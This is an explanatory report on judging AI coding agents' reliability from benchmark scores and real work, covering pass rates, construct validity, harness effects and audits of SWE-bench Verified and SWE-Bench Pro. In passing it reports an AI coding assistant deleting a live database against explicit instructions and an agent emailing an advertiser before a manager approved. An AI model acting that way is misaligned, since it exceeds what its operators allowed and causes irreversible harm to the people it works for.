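# How to judge an AI model's reliability from benchmark scores and from real work

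## What it means to rely on a model, and what counts as evidence

A large language model is a trained program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. Companies and individuals now give these models work that employees used to do, and they have to decide how far to trust the results. They have two main kinds of evidence. One is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which people use to compare models. The other is work that models have already done, especially long, loosely specified jobs in real software. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate what a model will do in practice, because developers can train for any task precise enough to score automatically. They add that benchmarks can also understate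 it, because a model may fail over an incidental obstacle, such as a "prove you are human" puzzle on a web page, that has little to do with the skill being tested.

### A team with forty bug reports a month

Suppose a software team maintains a company's billing program and receives about forty bug reports a month. It must decide whether an AI system may handle the reports at all and, if so, whether a person must review each fix before it goes into the program. Such arrangements are already common. GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, lets a user assign a bug report to an AI system called Copilot, which proposes a change and requests a review. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the change arrives as a draft that a person must approve, and the developer who asked for the work cannot approve it. GitHub's *Review output from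 Copilot* advises checking the change as thoroughly as any other contribution. So the team starts from reviewing every fix and must decide whether it can safely do less.

Suppose a customer reports that invoices dated 29 February show the wrong total. A *model* on its own can only produce text. To fix the bug, it has to open files, change them and run the program, so engineers put it inside a *harness*, the surrounding software that supplies tools, instructions and limits. An *agent* is a model that works this way in a loop, taking an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. If a team runs a model in a different harness from the one used to obtain its score, the team is using a different agent from the one that was scored.

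A *run* is one attempt by the agent at a task, such as fixing the invoice bug. Models produce somewhat different output each time, so another run on the same report may take different steps and end with a different result. The *grader*, which can be a set of automatic tests, a person, or another model, determines whether a run succeeded. The *pass rate* is the share of runs that the grader accepts. If the agent makes one run on each of the month's forty reports and the grader accepts 32, the pass rate is 80%.

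A fix that the grader accepts may still be wrong. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 changes that five coding agents had made and popular open-source projects had accepted, along with 5,044 changes by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. Projects may give agents different kinds of work than they give people, so the gap may not reflect quality alone. But it does show that counting accepted changes is not enough to judge reliability. A fault in accepted work that checking did not catch is called an *escaped defect*, and these faults do the most harm to the billing team.

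### Two models that both score 80%

*Capability* is what a model can do at least some of the time. *Reliability* covers how consistently the model succeeds, how well it handles small changes, how predictable its failures are, and how much harm they do. A single pass rate mixes the two.

Two hypothetical models each attempt the same ten bug reports many times, and both have a pass rate of 80%. The *patchy* model always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. The *erratic* model solves each of the ten in 80% of its attempts, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will fail.

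The team would use the two models differently. If the patchy model's two failures both involve dates, the team can send reports about dates to a person and let the agent handle the rest with light checking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument, that failures allow targeted repairs and sensible guardrails only when they fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks. With the erratic model, the team has no category of report to hold back. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) notes that "an automation that succeeds four times in five still has to be supervised," and here that means checking all forty of the month's fixes to find the eight or so bad ones.

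The erratic model is nonetheless the more capable of the two, since it can solve all ten reports. If the team's tests can identify a correct fix, three attempts at a report would include at least one success 99 times in 100. Running the patchy model again on the two reports it fails achieves nothing. Which model is worth more therefore depends partly on how good the tests are.

The patchy model's advantage over the erratic one also depends on whether anyone can describe which reports it fails on. Bug reports rarely repeat word for word. If the model's two failures have nothing visible in common, the team can't predict whether it will handle tomorrow's report, and it is little easier to work with than the erratic model. The team needs consistency across different reports of the same kind. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* measures this kind of consistency, using ten instances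 of each type of task on a business-software platform. GPT-5.4 had about the same success rate whether it worked through typed commands or web pages, but it handled all ten instances of 45.5% of the task types with typed commands and only 15.2% through web pages. Two Claude models were more consistent through web pages, so neither method is more dependable in general.

Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of those 24 in every run. About 78% of the variation in its scores was between tasks, as it would be for a patchy model, and the rest was between runs of the same task. Someone who saw only one run could not have told the dependable successes from the lucky ones.

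Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, found a wider spread when they ran agents three times on each of 100 simulated office workdays. The best agent, which used OpenAI's Astra 6.2, solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once in three runs, and 50.0% every time. If it had solved the same tasks on every run, all three figures would have been about 68%. If it had instead had the same 68.2% chance of solving every task, independently on each run, it would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% every time.

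One of those tasks also shows that trying again works only when a mistake can be undone. The agent acts as a television programming director who must rearrange a schedule. In one run it does everything correctly. In the other two it emails an advertiser to offer a replacement slot before the sales manager has agreed, and a later correction can't unsend that email. The billing team can throw away a bad draft and start over because its agent doesn't also write to customers.

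### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, which they found recurring in aviation, nuclear power, car making, industrial process control and other fields where failures can kill:

- *Consistency* means that the agent reaches the same result when it gets the same bug report again under the same conditions.
- *Robustness* means that its work holds up when something small changes, such as the customer's wording or a tool that times out.
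- *Predictability* means that people can tell in advance which fixes to doubt, for instance because the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- *Bounded harm*, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety in a narrow sense, means that when the agent does fail, the damage stays small.

Each part has a counterpart in engineering practice. Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time. Car-safety standards cover the limits of sensors that are working as designed. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is. Aviation authorities also aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An average success rate can't express that target because it ignores severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave bounded harm out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well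 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. One real failure they cite is a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from capability because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that the distinction would disappear for a model that never failed, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that models are far from perfect on realistic work and that people keep finding harder work to give them. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of the strongest public models of late 2026 scored 50.0% on CoworkerBench, which suggests that the distinction still matters.

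Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition applies to AI agents yet, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face, or what its normal conditions are. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the established methods can be adapted. They hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They also hold that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

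The doubters have a point about agents in general, but reliability is easier to define for a narrow job. The billing team could define a failure as an accepted fix that leaves the bug in place, breaks something else or alters payment records. It could limit the conditions to reports about invoices, with one model in one harness. Pan and colleagues stress that such evidence holds only while the conditions stay materially the same. If the vendor replaces the model, earlier results may no longer apply.

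How much reliability the team needs depends on who checks the agent's work before it reaches the customer. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The reliability needed also depends on how often faults are missed and how much harm they do.

### Whether a test measures what people think it measures

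Before the team can use a score in its decision, it has to know what the score measures. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing. Psychologists can't measure anxiety directly, as they can height, so they build a test and then have to show that it tracks anxiety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits Cronbach and Meehl with the original formulation in 1955, and treats a model's "mathematical reasoning" as the same kind of hidden quantity.

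*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A problem with any of the three can make the score misleading. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles awkward ones.

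Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Newer benchmarks may be better in these respects, but buyers should not assume that they are.

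Researchers can check construct validity with data. Tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different things should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with one another as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability did. One test of social bias agreed more with the reasoning tests than with the other bias tests. High scores on two differently named benchmarks may therefore be largely the same evidence. The study used only tests that a model answers in a single exchange, so its results do not automatically apply to agents.

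Barres and colleagues found that a broad index of general capability closely tracked how agents did on most of the CoworkerBench checks, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. For checks on keeping information confidential, the correlation was 0.30. If the billing team's agent will see customers' private data, a general score is weak evidence of how well it will keep that data private.

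### Five kinds of evidence

The team can draw on evidence ranging from short questions with known answers to its own bug reports. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of the first kind, with 2,500 academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make a limited claim for it, that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. SWE-bench Verified, which gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects, is closer to the team's work. According to Anthropic, a fix passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already worked.

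Results on long tasks are often reported as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. Evidence from finished projects usually consists of single cases. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, though the app had a sound switch that did nothing. They warn that one success shows that a task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

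| Kind of evidence | What it observes | What it leaves unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle score | Whether the model finds the known answer to a short, self-contained problem | Work in a large codebase; unclear or unstated requirements |
| Repository score | Whether a change to existing code passes the tests | Faults outside the tests; whether the project's maintainers would want the change |
| Long-task result | How long a task can be before success falls to a stated rate | The length at which success is near certain; work messier than the test tasks |
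| Finished project | That a large result is possible, and what it looks like in detail | Failed attempts; the typical result; human help that nobody recorded |
| Own trial | How one agent does on the team's own work, under its own grader | Rare failures; behaviour after the model or harness changes |

A trial run by the billing team itself comes closest to answering its question, but the results are only as reliable as the grading. Having another model grade the work without specific instructions is risky. When Barres and colleagues had five models grade CoworkerBench runs without the tasks' own checks, four of the five missed more than half of the failures. A trial can also be too small to show rare failures. If one fix in 200 did serious damage, a team with forty reports a month would see no cases in about four months out of five.

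## Reading a score on a puzzle-style benchmark

A *puzzle-style benchmark* is a set of short, self-contained problems, each with a checkable right answer. Two of the best known are Humanity's Last Exam, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games that need no specialist knowledge. Scores on these tests are often published when a new model is released, before anyone has tried the model on real work such as a billing program.

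### An exam written by specialists

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 subject experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. To answer one published question, a model has to give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Every question is multiple-choice or has a short exact answer, so grading can be automatic. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

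Phan and colleagues tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Human reviewers then checked the remaining questions in two rounds. Scale Labs, part of the company that created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, also used models with web search to find and remove questions that were easy to look up.

Questions were kept only if the models of the time got them wrong, so scores were bound to be low at first. The best score in early 2025, 8%, therefore didn't measure the share of hard academic questions in general that models could answer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools usually mean web search and a way to run code, so the later score is closer to an open-book exam result.

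### Games without instructions

The newest version of ARC-AGI tests how a model learns something unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions. In the game tu93, the player is in a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to work out by trial and error what the keys do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning.

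A model earns points by finishing levels in few moves. Its score for a level is

(moves a good human player needed ÷ moves the model needed)²

A model that takes 100 moves on a level where the human took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Taking twice as many moves as the human did gives a score of 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15, so a model that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

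The foundation reports that people can solve all the games. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. An average person would probably not finish all the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a staff review of 160 recordings of later models' play, which found that a model could understand what a single move did and still misunderstand the game as a whole. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

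### One model, two scores

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's maker designed for it. Both harnesses use the same games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports equally large gaps for later models.

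| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, though its figures for the other three models match their adapter runs. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and trails GPT-6.2 Astra in the second. The first column is more relevant to a team whose harness discards the model's reasoning between steps, and the second to a team whose harness keeps it.

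Testers disagree about how much help is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official setup had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings open to all customers are acceptable but harnesses made for the benchmark are not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. His rule makes sense because such harnesses can produce gains on one game that don't carry over to another, and those gains are poor evidence of general ability. One harness that researchers developed on a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

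Prompts and settings usually matter less on plain question-and-answer tests. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running it used four different prompts and several settings for the randomness of the model's output. When Epoch AI tried various combinations on one OpenAI model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

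The company that hosts a model can affect its score. Epoch AI found that some hosts of freely available models returned empty or cut-off answers. On one route, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same. A team that rents a model from a third party should check that it performs as well as its published score.

### How large a gap has to be

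The 74% and the 80% may not differ at all. The 198 questions are a sample of all the questions that the test's makers could have written, and another 198 would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. For questions that are either right or wrong, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. At 77% on GPQA-Diamond, this is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), which is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side covers the model's true level about 95% of the time, so a score of 77% is compatible with anything from about 71% to 83%.

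A comparison of two scores includes the error in both. Here the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 6-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least 6 points about one time in six. Looking at the questions on which the models disagree could give a sharper comparison, but that requires both models' answers to every question, not just the headline scores.

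Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, according to Epoch AI. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in individual runs, but not in which questions are on the test. Only adding questions reduces the latter, and halving the standard error takes four times as many. A score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, has a standard error of 0.9 points.

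ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, so the formula gives only an upper limit on its error. Its main leaderboard uses 55 games, and at a score of 70% the limit is about 6 points. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead in the standard harness could therefore be partly luck.

### Wrong keys, full marks and leaked answers

The standard error covers only chance, not wrong answer keys, and the way Phan and colleagues selected hard questions can concentrate questions with wrong keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong key, and the models can answer 70% of the other 970. Removing the questions whose keys the models match takes out 679 sound questions and leaves 291. It also leaves nearly all 30 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer doesn't match the key. Faulty questions rise from 3% of the submissions to about 9% of the exam. Reviewers then have to find them,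 so Phan and colleagues held a public review after release. The exam's makers have since issued a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, on which Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

Faulty tasks also lower the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an extreme case, a security benchmark called ExploitGym. To pass a task, the model has to use a known flaw to run its own code inside a program. The benchmark's makers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so 60% would be close to the highest possible score.

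A test is *saturated* when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list have the same score, 98.5%, on the original ARC-AGI from 2019. They include GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the same list puts at 99.95% and 35% on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both GPQA-Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. Scores can also be too low to separate models. In March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so a buyer could not sensibly use those scores to choose among them.

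*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles are grids of numbers, which people see as colours. The ARC Prize Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle without mentioning the benchmark or the colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as the benchmark does. The foundation concluded that ARC-AGI material was well represented in the model's training. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the secret test puzzles.

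Keeping questions secret prevents direct leaks, and Phan and colleagues hold back a private set of questions to compare with the public set. Secrecy is less effective against training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. For the third version, it deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones.

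A model with web access can also find answers during the test. Epoch AI warns that an agent may come across the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it, and that testers have to keep updating their lists of blocked sites. Any score "with tools" depends partly on how well the testers kept those lists up to date.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as Desai and colleagues found. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses this pattern to put many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a single ability number, C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score is

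1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer adjusts all the numbers until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. Because all the models are on the same scale, people can compare two that never took the same tests.

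Scores on different benchmarks rise together largely because they have common causes. Larger models, more training data and training in step-by-step reasoning all help with many kinds of problem. Developers also try to improve scores on many benchmarks at the same time. A model's scores on some benchmarks therefore help predict its scores on others, but this doesn't show that models have a single faculty of intelligence.

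The factor can roughly predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, but only if the test resembles those in the index. On CoworkerBench, for example, general capability was a poor predictor of how well agents protected confidential information.

The index is also less useful for choosing between current models than its good fit suggests, because much of that fit comes from comparing old, weak models with new, strong ones. Buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of each other, whose ability numbers are close. Particular strengths and the choice of harness can then affect scores more than the shared factor does. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when ARC Prize listed the model at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

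### What a high score leaves out

A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is good evidence that a model can do difficult academic reasoning when someone has stated the problem precisely. Bug reports are rarely that precise. For example, a customer who complains about an invoice dated 29 February doesn't say whether the company should also correct invoices it has already sent, or whether an accountant relies on the old totals.

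ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this situation because the player has to discover the goal. But each game has one fixed goal, and the level ends when the player reaches it. The billing agent gets no such signal when it has understood what the customer wanted. ARC Prize itself warns that the games are predictable and closed-ended and don't represent real-world complexity. The designers also aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes, while a change to a billing program can take days.

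Most headline scores also don't show whether a model can succeed repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on families of four questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so most of the drop comes from small error rates adding up. Even if the billing team's bug reports were as easy as these questions, a model that got 97% of fixes right could be expected to make about one bad fix in each month's forty.

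The score also doesn't reflect how much harm an error would do. Each wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam lowers the score by 1/2,500 of the total, and a bad move in ARC-AGI-3 usually adds a few moves.

Accuracy also doesn't show a model's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Every model that Phan and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 70%, so its stated confidence was typically more than 70 percentage points away from its actual accuracy. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so their confidence didn't help in deciding which answers to check. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a higher accuracy score doesn't prove that they are.

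### Whether puzzle gains carry over to real work

In 2025 a founder of a security start-up argued on the forum LessWrong that recent benchmark gains mostly had not carried over to real work. The start-up used language models to search large codebases for security flaws. Switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had brought a clear improvement. Later models scored higher on public benchmarks but made little difference to results on the company's own benchmark or to its developers' ability to find new flaws. Founders in other industries had described similar experiences.

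This account comes from one company, which had an interest in how people judged its product. A harness designed for earlier models may also have made later ones perform worse, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how large that effect can be. Still, the founder identified a real difference between the tests and the job. Public security tests typically gave a model an isolated piece of code or a small web application, while the start-up's tool had to navigate a program too large for the model to read at once and work out what the program was meant to protect. The models also kept reporting problems that no attacker could exploit, even when instructed not to.

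By mid-2026 there was much more evidence. In April Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the flaw.

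The model clearly improved at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a specialised version of the ECI, which put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The gains extended beyond short puzzles. Anthropic's tests on real software also showed a gain. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and further progress on shorter security challenges.

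The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A trial of old and new models on the same code with the same budget would separate the effect of the model's skill from that of the spending, but Epoch AI had no such trial.

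Even so, this evidence contradicts the strong claim that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work. The start-up may well have been right about its own product in early 2025. One of its main complaints was false alarms, and Epoch AI concluded that fewer false alarms were among the new model's most likely advantages. The model can test a suspected flaw by trying to build an exploit for it, and if the exploit works, the flaw is real.

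That check may explain why some gains carry over better than others. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check the result. Similarly, the AI critic Gary Marcus called GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but predicted many problems on open-ended tasks. If both are right, the billing team should start by having the agent fix wrong totals that a test can reproduce, and leave requests such as "make the invoices clearer" to people.

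## Reading a score on tasks taken from real codebases

A *repository task* asks an agent to change an existing codebase, and automatic tests usually check whether the change works. This is much closer to the billing team's job than an exam question or a puzzle game. For a year and a half, the standard set of such tasks was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped using in February 2026.

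### One task, from bug report to grade

Pylint is a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, the diagram should have shown "a : String".

That complaint is the issue text of a SWE-bench Verified task that appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent gets the complaint and a copy of pylint's code from just before a human developer fixed the problem. Without access to the tests, it has to find the right place in the code and produce a *patch*, a set of lines to add and remove.

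The patch must then pass every test in two groups. The *fail-to-pass* tests, which come from the human developer's fix, fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed on the old code and must still pass, so they catch patches that break something else. For the billing team's bug, a fail-to-pass test might create an invoice dated 29 February and check the total, and the pass-to-pass tests would check invoices for other dates.

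The pylint task is faulty. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function by that name, a name that doesn't appear in the complaint. An agent that makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but gives its function another name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

Human reviewers were supposed to remove tasks like this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that all 500 tasks are in Python and come from twelve open-source projects, with nearly half from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Bug fixes make up 87%. The reviewers judged that an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another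 52% within an hour. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

The selection method favours small, clearly defined tasks. SWE-bench includes only changes that came with new or altered tests, and reviewers removed unclear requests to create SWE-bench Verified. The 29 February bug would suit the benchmark well. A request to support another country's tax rules probably would not, so a score on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about that kind of work.

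### Why OpenAI gave it up

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one specific solution, as in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, a developer on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three problems in one function at once. The task describes only one of these problems, but the tests check all three.

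The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model kept failing them. That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

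Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, probably because of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. One requires a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identifier of another Django task, the model reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix. Leaked answers distort scores more when tests are unfair, because a test that requires an unguessable detail favours models trained on the answer.

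A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), had two AI models read the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified. It flagged the 23% of tasks where both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. In one flagged task, the goal is to stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the form returns exactly "0-0-0", though returning the submitted values would also stop the crash.

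Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Part of that increase comes from bad patches, which weaker tests also let through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is reasonable evidence that strict tests had been rejecting good patches, although Aggarwal and Hu treat the 61% as an upper limit.

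### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, the company behind Scale Labs, built it from larger changes to real projects. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task includes written requirements and the names of any new functions, to prevent failures like the one in pylint. Scale Labs reported a best score of 23.3% at launch, when most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

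The day after OpenAI's recommendation, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to follow it. An audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude for the post, found many tests that barely checked the requested change. One task required a wrong answer. It involves the rule "is not one of" in a program named flipt. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should give "true", but the test expects "false". In mid-June, Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

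OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two and excludes any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

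The faults fell mainly into four kinds:

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand one way of writing the fix, and correct alternatives fail | Lowers it |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Lowers it, except for a model that remembers the original fix |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, and incomplete fixes pass | Raises it |
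| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Lowers it |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It asked for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, because the tests in ordinary projects are meant to confirm one change.

### What 80.3% could mean

A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, you can learn little about the model from 219 of the results, and its real performance is its pass rate on the other 512 tasks.

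The model's true pass rate on sound tasks could be anywhere from about 72% to 100%. It would be 72% if the model passed all 219 broken tasks, because it would then have passed 587 − 219 = 368 of the 512 sound ones. It would be 100% if all 144 of its failures were on broken tasks. In general, for a score s and a broken share b, the lowest possible pass rate on sound tasks is (s − b)/(1 − b), and the highest is s/(1 − b), capped at 100%. Using the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks instead of 219 lowers the bottom of the range to 70%.

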